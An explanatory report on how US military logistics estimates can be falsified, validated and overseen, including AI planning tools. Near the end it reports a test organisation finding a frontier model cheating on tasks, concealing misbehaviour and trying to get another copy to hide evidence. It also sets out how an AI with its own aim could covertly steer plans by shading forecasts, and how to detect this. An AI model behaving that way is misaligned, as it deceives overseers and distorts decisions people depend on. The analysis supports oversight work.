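DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)* summarises fiscal year 2023 exercises in which test teams played the attacker at nine major military commands, including Transportation Command. Most of the commands had effective outer defences, but once the testers got past those, they generally succeeded at the expense of the command's missions. DOT&E thought a persistent enemy would very probably get past them too, given time. The detailed reports are classified, so the public cannot see how Transportation Command did or whether the testers changed any logistics figures.

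It is also unclear how a staff would react to false figures. An older DOT&E annual report found that the officers running exercises seldom let participants experience realistic cyber effects. By 2023 several commands, led by Indo-Pacific Command, had made their exercises more realistic. But the test teams were understaffed and had lost many of their most experienced members.

The same shortage affected the F-35. The programme scheduled nine cyber tests for fiscal year 2025 but carried out three, according to DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026). This was mainly because the operational test team lost a large part of its cyber staff during the year. The programme office's other funding priorities also limited opportunities for testing. Planners moved the remaining tests to fiscal year 2026.

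The tests that did take place found new weaknesses, although DOT&E credited the programme with fixing many of the old ones. Testers could use only permanently grounded jets. Engineers also needed those jets for software development, so the testers had to limit tests that might damage them. The programme had set aside a retired test aircraft for this work, but its transfer was late. DOT&E recommended deeper testing of the jet and its logistics software, ALIS and ODIN.

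With three tests out of nine, the Pentagon had less evidence than it had planned about the F-35's system, in which squadrons' records pass through shared servers. This does not show that the records are easy to change.

### Catching a false figure

The simplest defence is an independent count, in which someone inspects the equipment and reports the number without using the suspect system. The count need not cover everything. Suppose a division's advance needs 45 working tankers, and the records list 16 of the fuel battalion's 60 as broken, leaving 44, but three of the 16 actually work. An officer who inspects five tankers chosen at random from all 60 has a 23 per cent chance of finding at least one false entry. Choosing the five at random from the 16 listed as broken raises the chance to 71 per cent. To look for a hidden shortage, the officer would instead inspect tankers listed as working.

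A staff can also check for false data by comparing sources, but this only works if the sources are separate. Vantage draws on GCSS-Army and passes readiness data to Maven, so a false entry in GCSS-Army could appear in all three, and their agreement would not show that the entry was correct. A carrier's booking, a port's gate count and a unit's packing list are better evidence, because different people make them and they should all describe the same containers.

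Honest mistakes make tampering much harder to detect, because in records as unreliable as the F-35's, a malicious entry would look like one more error. Better record-keeping therefore also defends against tampering, because a mismatch stands out more when there are few of them.

The third defence is a log of changes, which records who changed an entry, when, and its previous value. A unit can use the log to find everything that changed during a suspicious period and restore the earlier values. Volt Typhoon selectively deleted such logs to hide its activity, and CISA advises organisations to store them in a central system, separate from the machines they cover. In 2023, auditing was among the features that DOT&E had not yet seen in a complete version of the Pentagon's new security design. Even a complete log can't show whether an entry is true, since a false change may appear under the name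 of a mechanic who was authorised to make it.

A staff in a crisis may not have time for all these checks, but it could check just the figures that are about to rule out a plan. In the squadron example, an officer would call the flight line, on a link that doesn't depend on the logistics network, and ask someone to look at the two jets listed as in long-term repair. The call would catch a false entry whether a clerk made it by mistake or an enemy planted it.

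## Who checks the models, and can the forces that use them inspect them?

Someone who calls the flight line can correct a false record, but can't tell from the call whether a model turns correct records into a good forecast. The Pentagon relies on verification, validation and accreditation for that. Verification checks whether a model does what its designers specified, validation checks how well it matches the real world, and accreditation is an official's certification that it is acceptable for a particular purpose.

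### Checking one tanker forecast

In the earlier example, the forecast that counted against the division's advance was that 42 of the fuel battalion's 60 tankers would be working on day ten. Suppose the model behind that forecast has two rules. The first rule is that 5 per cent of working tankers break down on a day when each drives 200 kilometres, and that this rate rises in proportion to distance. The advance requires 260 kilometres a day, so 6.5 per cent break down daily. The second rule is that mechanics repair 15 per cent of the broken tankers each day.

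To verify the program, somebody works through a day by hand. The battalion starts with 44 working tankers and 16 broken ones, loses 2.9, gets back 2.4 and ends with 43.5. If the program gives 50, a programmer has probably applied the repair rate to all 60 tankers instead of the 16 broken ones. Verification needs no data from real tankers, so a program can pass even if both rules are wrong.

Analysts validate the model by comparing its forecasts with what real tankers did. The current Department of Defense instruction, *DoD Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation* (2024), makes each service the final judge of how shared models represent its own forces and gives the Defense Intelligence Agency the same role for foreign forces. If the tanker model included raids on convoys, the Army would judge how it represented the trucks, and the agency would judge how it represented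 the raiders.

The accreditation authority, the person or organisation that approves the model's use, then decides whether the model is good enough. The approval covers one "specific intended use". The statement of that use must describe the kind of problem, how the user will apply the model and the kind of results it produces.

Accreditation is limited to a particular use because the same error can be harmless in one job and serious in another. Suppose the day-ten forecast is typically wrong by four tankers. That is accurate enough for deciding how many brake lines to order. But the advance needs 45 tankers, and if the forecast is 42, errors of that size leave roughly a one-in-four chance of having enough. If a planner rejected the advance using a model accredited only for ordering parts, nobody would have judged the model accurate enough for that decision.

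### What the rules require

The instruction took effect on 17 September 2024, replacing one from 2009, and had not changed by November 2025. It requires verification and validation throughout a model's life, with more effort when using the results carries more risk. The records must identify the version, the sources and dates of the data, the assumptions and limitations, and who made the decision.

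A separate Department of Defense standard, *Documentation of Verification, Validation, and Accreditation (VV&A) for Models and Simulations* (2012), supplies templates for four documents: a plan and a report for verification and validation, and a plan and a report for accreditation. The 2012 edition was still active in June 2026. According to the 2008 edition, different groups normally prepare these documents, which makes it harder for one team to approve its own work.

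The more recent changes are in narrower rules. In December 2024 the Pentagon's test office issued *Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation for Operational Test and Evaluation* (Department of Defense, 2024), a manual for models used in operational and live-fire testing. In May 2025 the Army revised its own regulation, *Management of Army Modeling and Simulation* (U.S. Army, 2025), updating its policy on verification, validation, and accreditation and setting up registries and catalogues of models. A registry could help a planner find out what a model's approval covers.

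The instruction defines a model broadly enough to include a forecast of working tankers. It is less clear whether the definition covers a screen that only adds up today's entries. The instruction also treats measures of uncertainty as a supplement to the main evidence and does not specify what a commander's display must show. An accreditation file could therefore record that the forecast is typically off by four tankers while the planner sees only a forecast of 42.

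Under the current text, long use is also only supplementary evidence, so the officials who defended the Pentagon's unchecked mobility models by citing decades of use would still need documented verification and validation.

### Why logistics forecasts are hard to validate

Wars are rare, so they provide few of the comparisons needed to validate a model. Suppose a model gives a battalion an 80 per cent chance of having enough tankers on each of 50 occasions, and the battalion has enough on only 30. A correct model would do that badly about once in a thousand times, so analysts could safely reject this one. If the battalion had enough on three of five occasions, the success rate would be the same, but a correct model would do that badly about one time in four. Peacetime can supply 50 occasions, but a war may supply only five, and if they all come from one campaign, the battalions share the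 same weather, roads and enemy, so they amount to fewer than five independent tests.

Peacetime records have a different weakness, because they describe peacetime use. If the battalion drives about 200 kilometres a day in training, its records fit a breakdown rate of five per cent a day as well as they fit one of five per cent per 200 kilometres. For the advance, a model that counts breakdowns by the day predicts 45 working tankers on day ten, which is just enough, while a model that counts them by distance predicts 42, which is too few. More training data gathered at 200 kilometres a day would not show which model is right.

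Repairs triggered by a forecast also remove the evidence needed to check it. If the unit in the earlier gearbox example replaces all 65 flagged gearboxes, it will record no failures among them and four among the rest. An analyst who relied on those records alone would conclude that the model was wrong every time, and a new model trained on them would treat the warning signs as harmless.

Validation also assumes that the records include the failures. ALIS does not log F-35 pilots' in-flight resets, so they would be missing from both the forecast and the data used to check it.

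### What analysts can test

The most direct test is for analysts to build the model on records up to a certain date, have it forecast the following months, and compare the forecasts with what happened. If they pick test days at random instead, the training data will include the day before and the day after each one, and the model will look more accurate than it is.

They should also compare the model with a simple estimate, such as the long-run average. In the earlier battalion example, that average was typically wrong by 3.4 tankers, so a model that is typically wrong by four would be less accurate than a number an officer could remember.

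The Army can test some wartime questions on a training ground. Suppose it keeps 15 tankers running for ten days. At 260 kilometres a day, the daily rule predicts seven or eight breakdowns and the distance rule about ten, which is too close to tell the rules apart. At 400 kilometres a day, the daily rule still predicts seven or eight but the distance rule predicts 15, and chance would seldom hide a difference that large. The modellers would therefore learn more from ten days of deliberately hard driving than from years of routine records. The test would not cover mines or air attack, and it would wear out some trucks.

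A unit could have a depot inspect the flagged parts it removes. If the parts are cheap and their failure is harmless, as with headlamps, the unit could also leave a random tenth of the flagged parts in place and count how many fail.

### A combat simulator and a readiness dashboard

Testers cannot stage every kind of combat with real aircraft, so they have pilots fly simulated missions in the F-35's Joint Simulation Environment. They used it in 2023 to finish the jet's initial operational tests. The jet's software has changed since, so the simulator needs a new model of the aircraft, which needs its own approval.

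DOT&E reported in March 2026 that the programme planned to deliver a first version by the end of 2025 after limited testing, without the verification and validation required for use in operational tests. That work would continue through fiscal year 2026, with formal accreditation early in fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026. Accreditation of both of the simulator's sites, in Maryland and Nevada, would follow in the last quarter of that fiscal year. The dates may have slipped, but outsiders can use them to decide when to ask whether the approval has happened.

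DOT&E can also reject a plan that neglects these checks. It reports that in fiscal year 2025 it approved 87 individual test plans and rejected one, along with one programme's overall test strategy. It rejected each because the programme had too few resources to verify, validate and accredit its models.

Less is public about the Army's readiness forecasts. *Army Directs Full Data Migration to Vantage to Boost Readiness, AI Integration* (Smith, 2025) describes an approval process for the data in Vantage, not for the forecasts. Each command identifies its critical data sets, checks that they follow the Army's rules and gets final approval from the Army's chief data and analytics officer. A data set can pass this process and still be used in a forecast that applies the wrong rule about distance.

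The Army may hold accreditation files for its forecasting models. Under the instruction, components share their results with outsiders only "as applicable", so the lack of public files is weak evidence about whether they exist. A planner inside the Army could find out for one model by asking for its accreditation report and reading the statement of intended use. If that statement covers ordering parts but not testing courses of action, planners shouldn't use the forecast to decide whether to keep a plan.

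### The cuts to the test office

Congress created the test office in 1983 to give itself and the defence secretary an independent view of whether weapons work. The office doesn't approve ordinary logistics models, but much of what the public knows about ALIS, including the missing resets, comes from its reports.

On 27 May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered cuts to the Pentagon's operational test office. His memorandum, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), said an internal review had found redundant and non-essential work that slowed the delivery of weapons. Accounts differ on how large the cuts were.

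| Account | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) | 94 staff, 82 of them civilians | 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader |
| GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), authorised civilian posts | 89 | 30 in June 2025, 45 in January 2026 |
| Warren and Norcross (2026), authorised civilian posts | 126 | 30 |

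Elizabeth Warren and Donald Norcross, senior Democrats on the congressional armed services committees, attribute their figure of 126 to GAO. GAO's table adds up to 89, so the larger figure probably counts something else. The figure of 30 is also out of date, since it later rose to 45.

DOT&E's oversight list fell from 265 programmes in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. DOT&E says it reviewed the list against set criteria and merged some entries, so not every missing entry is a weapon that lost oversight. But the number of posts fell faster. According to GAO's table, the four groups that follow particular kinds of weapon had 62 posts before the cut and 28 in January 2026, or about four programmes per post before and six after.

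Staff told GAO that they had to take on more programmes, or programmes outside their expertise, and that weapons with undocumented shortfalls were now more likely to reach troops. Ending a support contract also cut them off from test data for about two months. GAO found that the changes had streamlined some processes. Its evidence on the risk is mostly the judgement of staff who lost colleagues. They are informed but not neutral, and GAO would find it hard to count shortfalls that nobody documented.

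Outsiders also lost access on 30 July 2026, when the office moved 25 years of unclassified annual reports behind a login for holders of military identity cards, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026). The Pentagon said adversaries could use AI to combine the reports into detailed profiles of American weaknesses. That worry is reasonable for future reports, but it is a weak reason to withdraw old ones, which any interested government could have copied years ago and which the watchdog group POGO (2026) has republished. A budget analyst quoted in Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) argued that Congress would now have much less information for deciding how to buy weapons.

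### Who can look inside Vantage?

Whether users have the right to inspect a model is a separate question from whether the model has been validated or is correct. On Vantage, that right depends on who controls the data, the code and the models.

The records belong to the Army. Palantir says publicly that its customers own their data and decide who sees them, and that it sells software, not information. The company owns its platform's code and licenses it, as commercial software suppliers usually do. Ownership of models that soldiers or contractors build on the platform depends on each contract. The practical question is whether the Army could run those models anywhere else.

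In August 2025 the Army announced an agreement that combined 75 contracts and lets it buy up to $10 billion of Palantir's products over ten years, though it is not committed to spending that much. The Army expects to save money by buying in bulk, while critics worry that leaving Palantir will become harder as more work moves onto its platform. When New York's police replaced Palantir's software in 2017, the department and the company reportedly disagreed over whether the police would get their past analysis in a form their next system could use.

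A lack of access raised serious concerns about a different system, a prototype for commanding troops that Anduril was building with Palantir and others. In an internal memo from September 2025, an Army technology official warned that the Army could not control who saw what in the system or verify that its software was secure. The Army later said it had dealt with the problems, and Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform.

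The Army may be able to check a logistics estimate without the platform's code. If it can export the records and knows the model's rules, an analyst can rebuild the tanker forecast in a spreadsheet and see whether the result is also 42. GAO's electronic checks of the Army's vehicle records would not reveal a bad rule about distance.

### When nobody has checked

A brigade planner who doubts the forecast of 42 may be unable to see the breakdown rate behind it. The Army can fix that by showing the rate, the date of the data and the approved use beside the forecast. If the Army has no right to see that information, it needs a better contract, as with the F-35's technical data. Congress was considering "right to repair" rules for military equipment in late 2026, but Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On 'Right To Repair' Reform* reported doubts that major changes would survive.

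The government sometimes has the right to inspect a model and doesn't use it. The Pentagon was free to check its mobility models, and the test office kept its legal powers when it lost its staff. A stronger contract would not help in either case, because the government lacks people with the time and expertise to do the checks.

Some machine-learning models are hard to understand even for an engineer who has all the code and data, because they combine thousands of learned values that mean nothing individually. Analysts can still compare such a model's forecasts with outcomes and change one input at a time to see how the forecast responds. If they mark ten more tankers as broken and the number forecast to be available tomorrow goes up, they have found a fault without understanding the rest of the model.

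## What changes when AI systems produce the estimates?

The US Marine Corps, the Defense Logistics Agency and the Army use AI for parts of the logistics estimate. Some of their tools only retrieve records, others forecast a quantity or recommend a plan, and a few take actions such as placing an order.

### What the forces are using

A Marine planner checking whether a deployed unit has what it needs must search several databases and build a spreadsheet, which can take days. In August 2026 Marine Corps Forces, Pacific, the headquarters for Marines in that region, was testing a "logistics decision engine" that might do this in hours, according to Defense One's *Can AI help the Marines simplify sustainment in the Pacific?* (2026). The tool, Manifest, made by the company Tagup, holds data on more than 4 million suppliers and 16 million parts, and users can question it in plain language. It retrieves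 records and forecasts demand. The headquarters wants to see whether it can also make recommendations by generating courses of action and comparing their effects on readiness, cost and risk.

A few smaller Marine units already use Manifest. Tagup, which sells it, claims that Manifest cut purchasing costs in medical logistics by 25 per cent without harming readiness. Its theatre-level use is still a test.

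If software generates the courses of action, it can leave out an option before anyone tests it, whereas a staff that checks its own drafts with a formula at least knows which drafts failed.

The Defense Logistics Agency, which supplies most of the forces' consumable items, from clothing to repair parts, uses AI mainly to forecast. *Transforming defense logistics planning* (Bella, 2026) describes a model trained on ten years of purchases to predict how long suppliers take to deliver. In March 2025 the agency changed 165,000 lead times based on the model's recommendations, though its planners made exceptions where they did not trust the result. The agency estimates that the model will reduce the error in its lead times by 32 days.

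The agency uses a part's lead time, which is how long the supplier takes to deliver it, to decide when to reorder. Suppose units use one pump every ten days and the supplier takes 300 days to deliver, so the agency should reorder when 30 are left. If the model wrongly shortens the lead time to 200 days, the agency waits until 20 are left and has no pumps for the last 100 days before delivery. Staff planning an operation in those months would correctly count no pumps, and nobody would connect the lost option with a forecast from the year before. The Army's supply headquarters in the Pacific also uses AI to help decide what to store near where a war might happen, according to Defense One's *Army using AI, robot boats for Pacific logistics* (2026).

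Some of the Defense Logistics Agency's software acts directly, processing about 10,000 automated contract orders a day, according to Briefly's summary of Nextgov's *AI enhances Defense Logistics Agency’s end-to-end operations, CIO says* (2025). Konkel (2026) reports in *‘Digital employees’ are coming to the Defense Logistics Agency* that nearly 200 AI bots already run there autonomously. The agency itself reports the same number of "automations" of office processes, which usually follow fixed rules. If these are the same bots, many may contain little AI.

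In April 2026 the Army gave 42 teams of soldiers and civilians five days to learn the AI tools on Vantage and build something useful with them. Sulzona and Daker (2026) report in *Soldiers don't wait for AI. They build it* that the winning tools are already live. The first-prize winner, an aviation depot's dashboard, retrieves data on labour, materials and budgets. The runner-up combines ammunition, training and readiness data so that a division can make forecasts. The top level of the judges' scale for technical depth was "fully automated AI action". Collaboration between people and AI was worth 5 points out of 100. Accuracy was not one of the five scoring categories, though judges could have considered it under the quality of execution.

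In the first two weeks of the 2026 war with Iran, data specialists at US Transportation Command built about 33 apps, aiming for a first version of each within 24 hours, according to Vincent (2026) in *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators*. One app takes about 15 seconds to retrieve the previous day's movements and summarise them for the commander, General Randall Reed, a job that used to occupy four or five people for hours. The Vanguard USA's *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says* adds that other tools forecast demand for munitions and that about half of the 33 are still in use.

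### How the answers differ from a formula's

A formula gives the same result every time for the same inputs, and so does the lead-time model until someone retrains it. Language models, which work by predicting text, can give different answers to the same question. *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that language models alone are suited to analyzing text, answering questions and writing documents, and that other logistics uses require combining them with other tools. If a chat interface only passes a question to a fixed calculation, the question's wording matters less, but it can still affect which calculation runs.

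The wording can also set the threshold without anyone noticing. In the earlier example, a division's tankers could deliver 94.5 per cent of the fuel it needed. An officer who asks whether the tankers can support the advance has not specified how much fuel is enough, so "largely, yes" and "no, they fall short" are both reasonable answers. With a formula, someone would have had to choose a threshold, 90 or 100 per cent, and write it down.

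A model update can change an estimate too. If a supplier replaces the model, the forecast of working tankers might fall from 45 to 42 even though nothing has happened to the trucks. The staff could catch this by rerunning 50 old questions with known answers after every update. Accreditation covers only the version that officials checked, so it doesn't solve the problem by itself.

Language models can also explain their answers, but they produce the explanation the same way as the answer, by predicting text, so the explanation may not describe what produced the figure. If a model forecasts 42 tankers and gives heavy rain as the reason, the staff can remove the rain from the input and ask again. The rain was not the reason if the answer is still 42.

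Finally, one model can give many staffs the same error. More than 100,000 people use Maven, and the Defense Logistics Agency is moving to a single authoritative source of data, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Officials Detail Push to Make Data Ready for Mission AI* (2026). Engineers can correct a mistake in a shared system once for everybody, but two headquarters that get the same answer from it have not independently confirmed that answer. A shared system is also a better target for adversaries. Reed warned in September that they could manipulate algorithms and lead logisticians into "catastrophic decisions based on hallucinated intelligence", according to DefenseScoop's *AI to help make logistics less predictable and vulnerable to adversaries* (2026).

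### Honest error

Most harm will probably come from ordinary mistakes. ExecutiveGov's *Army Intelligence’s CAIO Talks Military AI Workforce Gaps* (2026) reports that Mario Roberts, chief AI officer for Army Intelligence, admitted the Army had recently deployed AI using an approach it later realised was wrong for the model. He also said the Army's workforce did not yet have the skills to train and run such models. He still thought the Army should move quickly, because it would not learn otherwise.

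Some of Transportation Command's wartime tools filled gaps in data on fuel and on the condition of aircraft and boats. Filling gaps is useful, but data are often missing for a reason. Suppose 48 of the fuel battalion's 60 tankers have reported and 36 of those work. A tool that assumes the other 12 work at the same rate adds nine, and the display shows 45, exactly enough for the advance. If the 12 are silent because they are under attack and only four still work, the true number is 40, and the staff has wrongly accepted the plan. If they are silent because all 12 are out on the road, the true number is 48. If the display marked nine of the 45 as assumed, the planner would know to radio the company that hasn't reported.

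### Improving the score instead of the force

The Pentagon has an AI tool called Monument that calculates which parts to buy to raise a weapon's readiness by a given percentage in a given time. Patrick Kelleher, the official in charge of materiel readiness, told a panel that maintenance spending had lost out in budget debates because the Pentagon could not say what the next dollar would buy (Luckenbaugh, 2026, *Pentagon Using AI to Address Weapon System Readiness Challenges*). Monument helps the Pentagon estimate this, but its recommendations depend on how its users measure readiness.

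Suppose a division has 200 vehicles, including 60 tankers, and $1 million for repairs. Fixing a light truck costs $50,000 and fixing a tanker costs $250,000. The advance needs 45 tankers.

| Repairs | Vehicles working | Readiness rate | Tankers working |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 150 | 75% | 42 |
| 20 light trucks | 170 | 85% | 42 |
| 4 tankers | 154 | 77% | 46 |

Software that maximises the readiness rate would choose the light trucks, and the staff would then have to drop the advance, even though the software had worked as designed. People trying to raise the rate make the same choice, but software can make it for every workshop at once.

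An AI system that can act might also raise the score without doing the work. In June 2026 METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, reported that it had detected cheating more often with GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's newest model, than with any other public model it had tested in the same way. METR gave the model software tasks and counted it as cheating when the model exploited flaws in the test or broke a task's rules instead of solving the problem.

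The model's cheating made its ability almost impossible to measure. METR estimates how long a task, measured in human working time, a model can complete with a 50% success rate. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, and METR considered neither figure robust. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's own documentation also acknowledges that the model sometimes cheated. OpenAI had to approve METR's report before publication, but METR says this did not change its conclusions.

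METR's tests are good evidence that a capable model may pursue a high score even when that means not doing the task as intended. They are weak evidence about how often a logistics system would do so, because METR tested software tasks and thinks the wording of instructions can affect the rate. The danger also depends on whether a system can change the records used to score it. A model that only produces forecasts cannot, but a bot that closes work orders can. An army could therefore bar every system from writing to those records.

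### Could an AI system steer the choice?

A system might also distort an estimate because it has an aim of its own. Having an aim in this sense doesn't require feelings. It means a steady tendency to push towards one result, which training could produce by accident. The argument goes like this:

1. An AI system has an aim that its users do not share.
2. It can tell which operation an estimate is for, and whether that operation would help or hinder the aim.
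3. The staff drops any plan whose figure misses a threshold.
4. For some plans, a change smaller than the usual error is enough to miss it.
5. Nobody carries out a dropped plan, so no failure exposes the false figure.
6. The system can therefore influence which operations take place without disobeying an order.

Steps 3 to 5 already apply to ordinary errors. Two false entries that looked like normal breakdowns were enough to remove the 24-jet squadron's mission. Any doubt about the argument must therefore concern the first two steps.

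METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour, and OpenAI told METR about other incidents, including attempts by the model to have another copy of itself hide evidence. But a tendency to cheat on a test is very different from an aim concerning the outcome of a war, which would have to persist across many separate tasks. METR found it reassuring that the misbehaviour was fairly obvious, since this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR would worry more if later models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

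The second step depends on the tool. The lead-time model uses purchasing history and has no information about an operation. A language model that receives the whole plan and writes courses of action for it has much more information.

The published accounts of the Marine, Army, Transportation Command and Defense Logistics Agency tools describe no case of steering. They were not investigations of the question, so this is weak evidence that it has not happened.

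A headquarters could look for steering by checking whether the errors favour one kind of operation. Even if the staff dropped the plan, they could count the working tankers on day ten and compare that number with the forecast, though the comparison is fair only if the tankers drove about as far as the forecast assumed. If unbiased forecasts are too low half the time, at least 16 out of 20 forecasts for one kind of operation would be too low by chance only about once in 170 times. But this test would miss a system that lowered only the three forecasts that mattered most, because an unbiased system would produce three low forecasts in a row one time in eight.

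It would be simpler to withhold the purpose of the estimate. An officer can leave out the operation and ask only how many of 60 tankers will still work after ten days at 260 kilometres a day. That also prevents a human analyst from biasing the figure, but it doesn't work for a tool that has to write the plan, because the tool needs to know the purpose.

### The case that AI widens the choice

Supporters of these tools expect them to give commanders more options. The U.S. Army's *AI-Driven Sustainment in Contested Logistics* argues that AI shortens planning and improves decisions under uncertainty. COA-GPT, a research system, produces courses of action from a mission description within seconds, according to *Data Analysis and Performance Evaluation of Simulation Deduction Based on LLMs* (2025). Speed alone could let staffs consider some good plans that they don't have time to test by hand.

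Software can also compare planning factors with records of past consumption, which could expose padding like the five officers' safety margins in the earlier fuel example. The Defense Logistics Agency has found a similar bias in its own forecasts, which overstate demand by 15 per cent, according to Bella. In the war with Iran, Spain blocked American access early on, and Transportation Command used AI agents to assess airfields, which presumably helped it find alternatives.

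Despite these benefits, fifty plans from one model may all be versions of the same idea. The commander can't read them all, so the software or the staff must choose which to show. Options are then excluded when plans are ranked rather than when they are tested for feasibility.

Testing many plans also makes it more likely that a bad one will pass. Suppose every plan has 90 per cent of the fuel it needs, and each estimate is typically wrong by five percentage points, independently of the others. The chance that at least one plan appears to have enough fuel is 7 per cent with three plans and 68 per cent with 50. The staff can guard against this by testing the best-looking plans again with fresh data, since the quick first round leaves them time.

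### Do the rules on autonomous weapons apply?

The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapon systems, as revised in 2023, probably does not apply directly to software that forecasts how many tankers will be working. The directive concerns weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action, and weapons that attack targets a person has selected.

The directive calls for people to exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force. A commander who chooses among three plans meets that standard, even if software removed a fourth that the commander would have preferred. The line between targeting software and readiness software is less clear with Maven, which helps identify potential targets and also receives readiness data.

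Other rules do apply to logistics software. The Pentagon's instruction on checking models covers forecasts, whether or not AI makes them. Air Force Materiel Command, which buys and maintains the Air Force's weapons, must now enter every use of AI in a registry and follow the Pentagon's 2021 guidance on responsible AI, according to ExecutiveGov's *AFMC Issues Data Strategy & Implementation Plan*. A registry shows that a tool exists and who runs it, but it would be more useful if each entry also recorded whether staffs use the tool to reject plans.

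### Four remedies

Staffs could show commanders the rejected plans, with the reason for each. If the software generates dozens of plans, the list should include only the near misses, and each reason should be the calculation ("45 tankers needed, 42 forecast") rather than an explanation written by a language model. This would expose honest errors and some steering. It would not reveal options the software never generated, so officers should draft some plans of their own before they see the software's.

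Forecasts could come with ranges. If the forecast of 42 tankers is typically wrong by four, the display should show 38 to 46, so the commander can see that 45 is possible. The range has to come from past errors, because a language model can produce a confident range as easily as a confident number. Staffs should also check the ranges against what happens. A system that shifted its forecasts on purpose would shift the ranges too.

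Logging overrides would show whether people or the software were right more often. The Defense Logistics Agency could already compare the model's lead times with actual deliveries for the items that planners exempted, because suppliers deliver those parts either way. Bella does not report such a comparison. The log should also record when staff accept a recommendation and how long they spent on it, since officers who accept everything within seconds are not really checking.

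The fourth remedy is a second estimate from a different method and different data. The method can be very simple. The Defense Logistics Agency's published forecast is 47 per cent accurate, while just repeating past demand is 50 per cent accurate. Suppose two methods each give the wrong answer on one plan in ten. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on one plan in 100, and their answers differ on 18, which an officer would then have to examine. If half of each method's errors come from the same faulty fuel data, both are wrong on about five plans in 100, and the staff gets no warning about those five. Two chatbots using the same database would have a similar problem, so the second estimate should start from a separate count, such as the battalion's own radio report.
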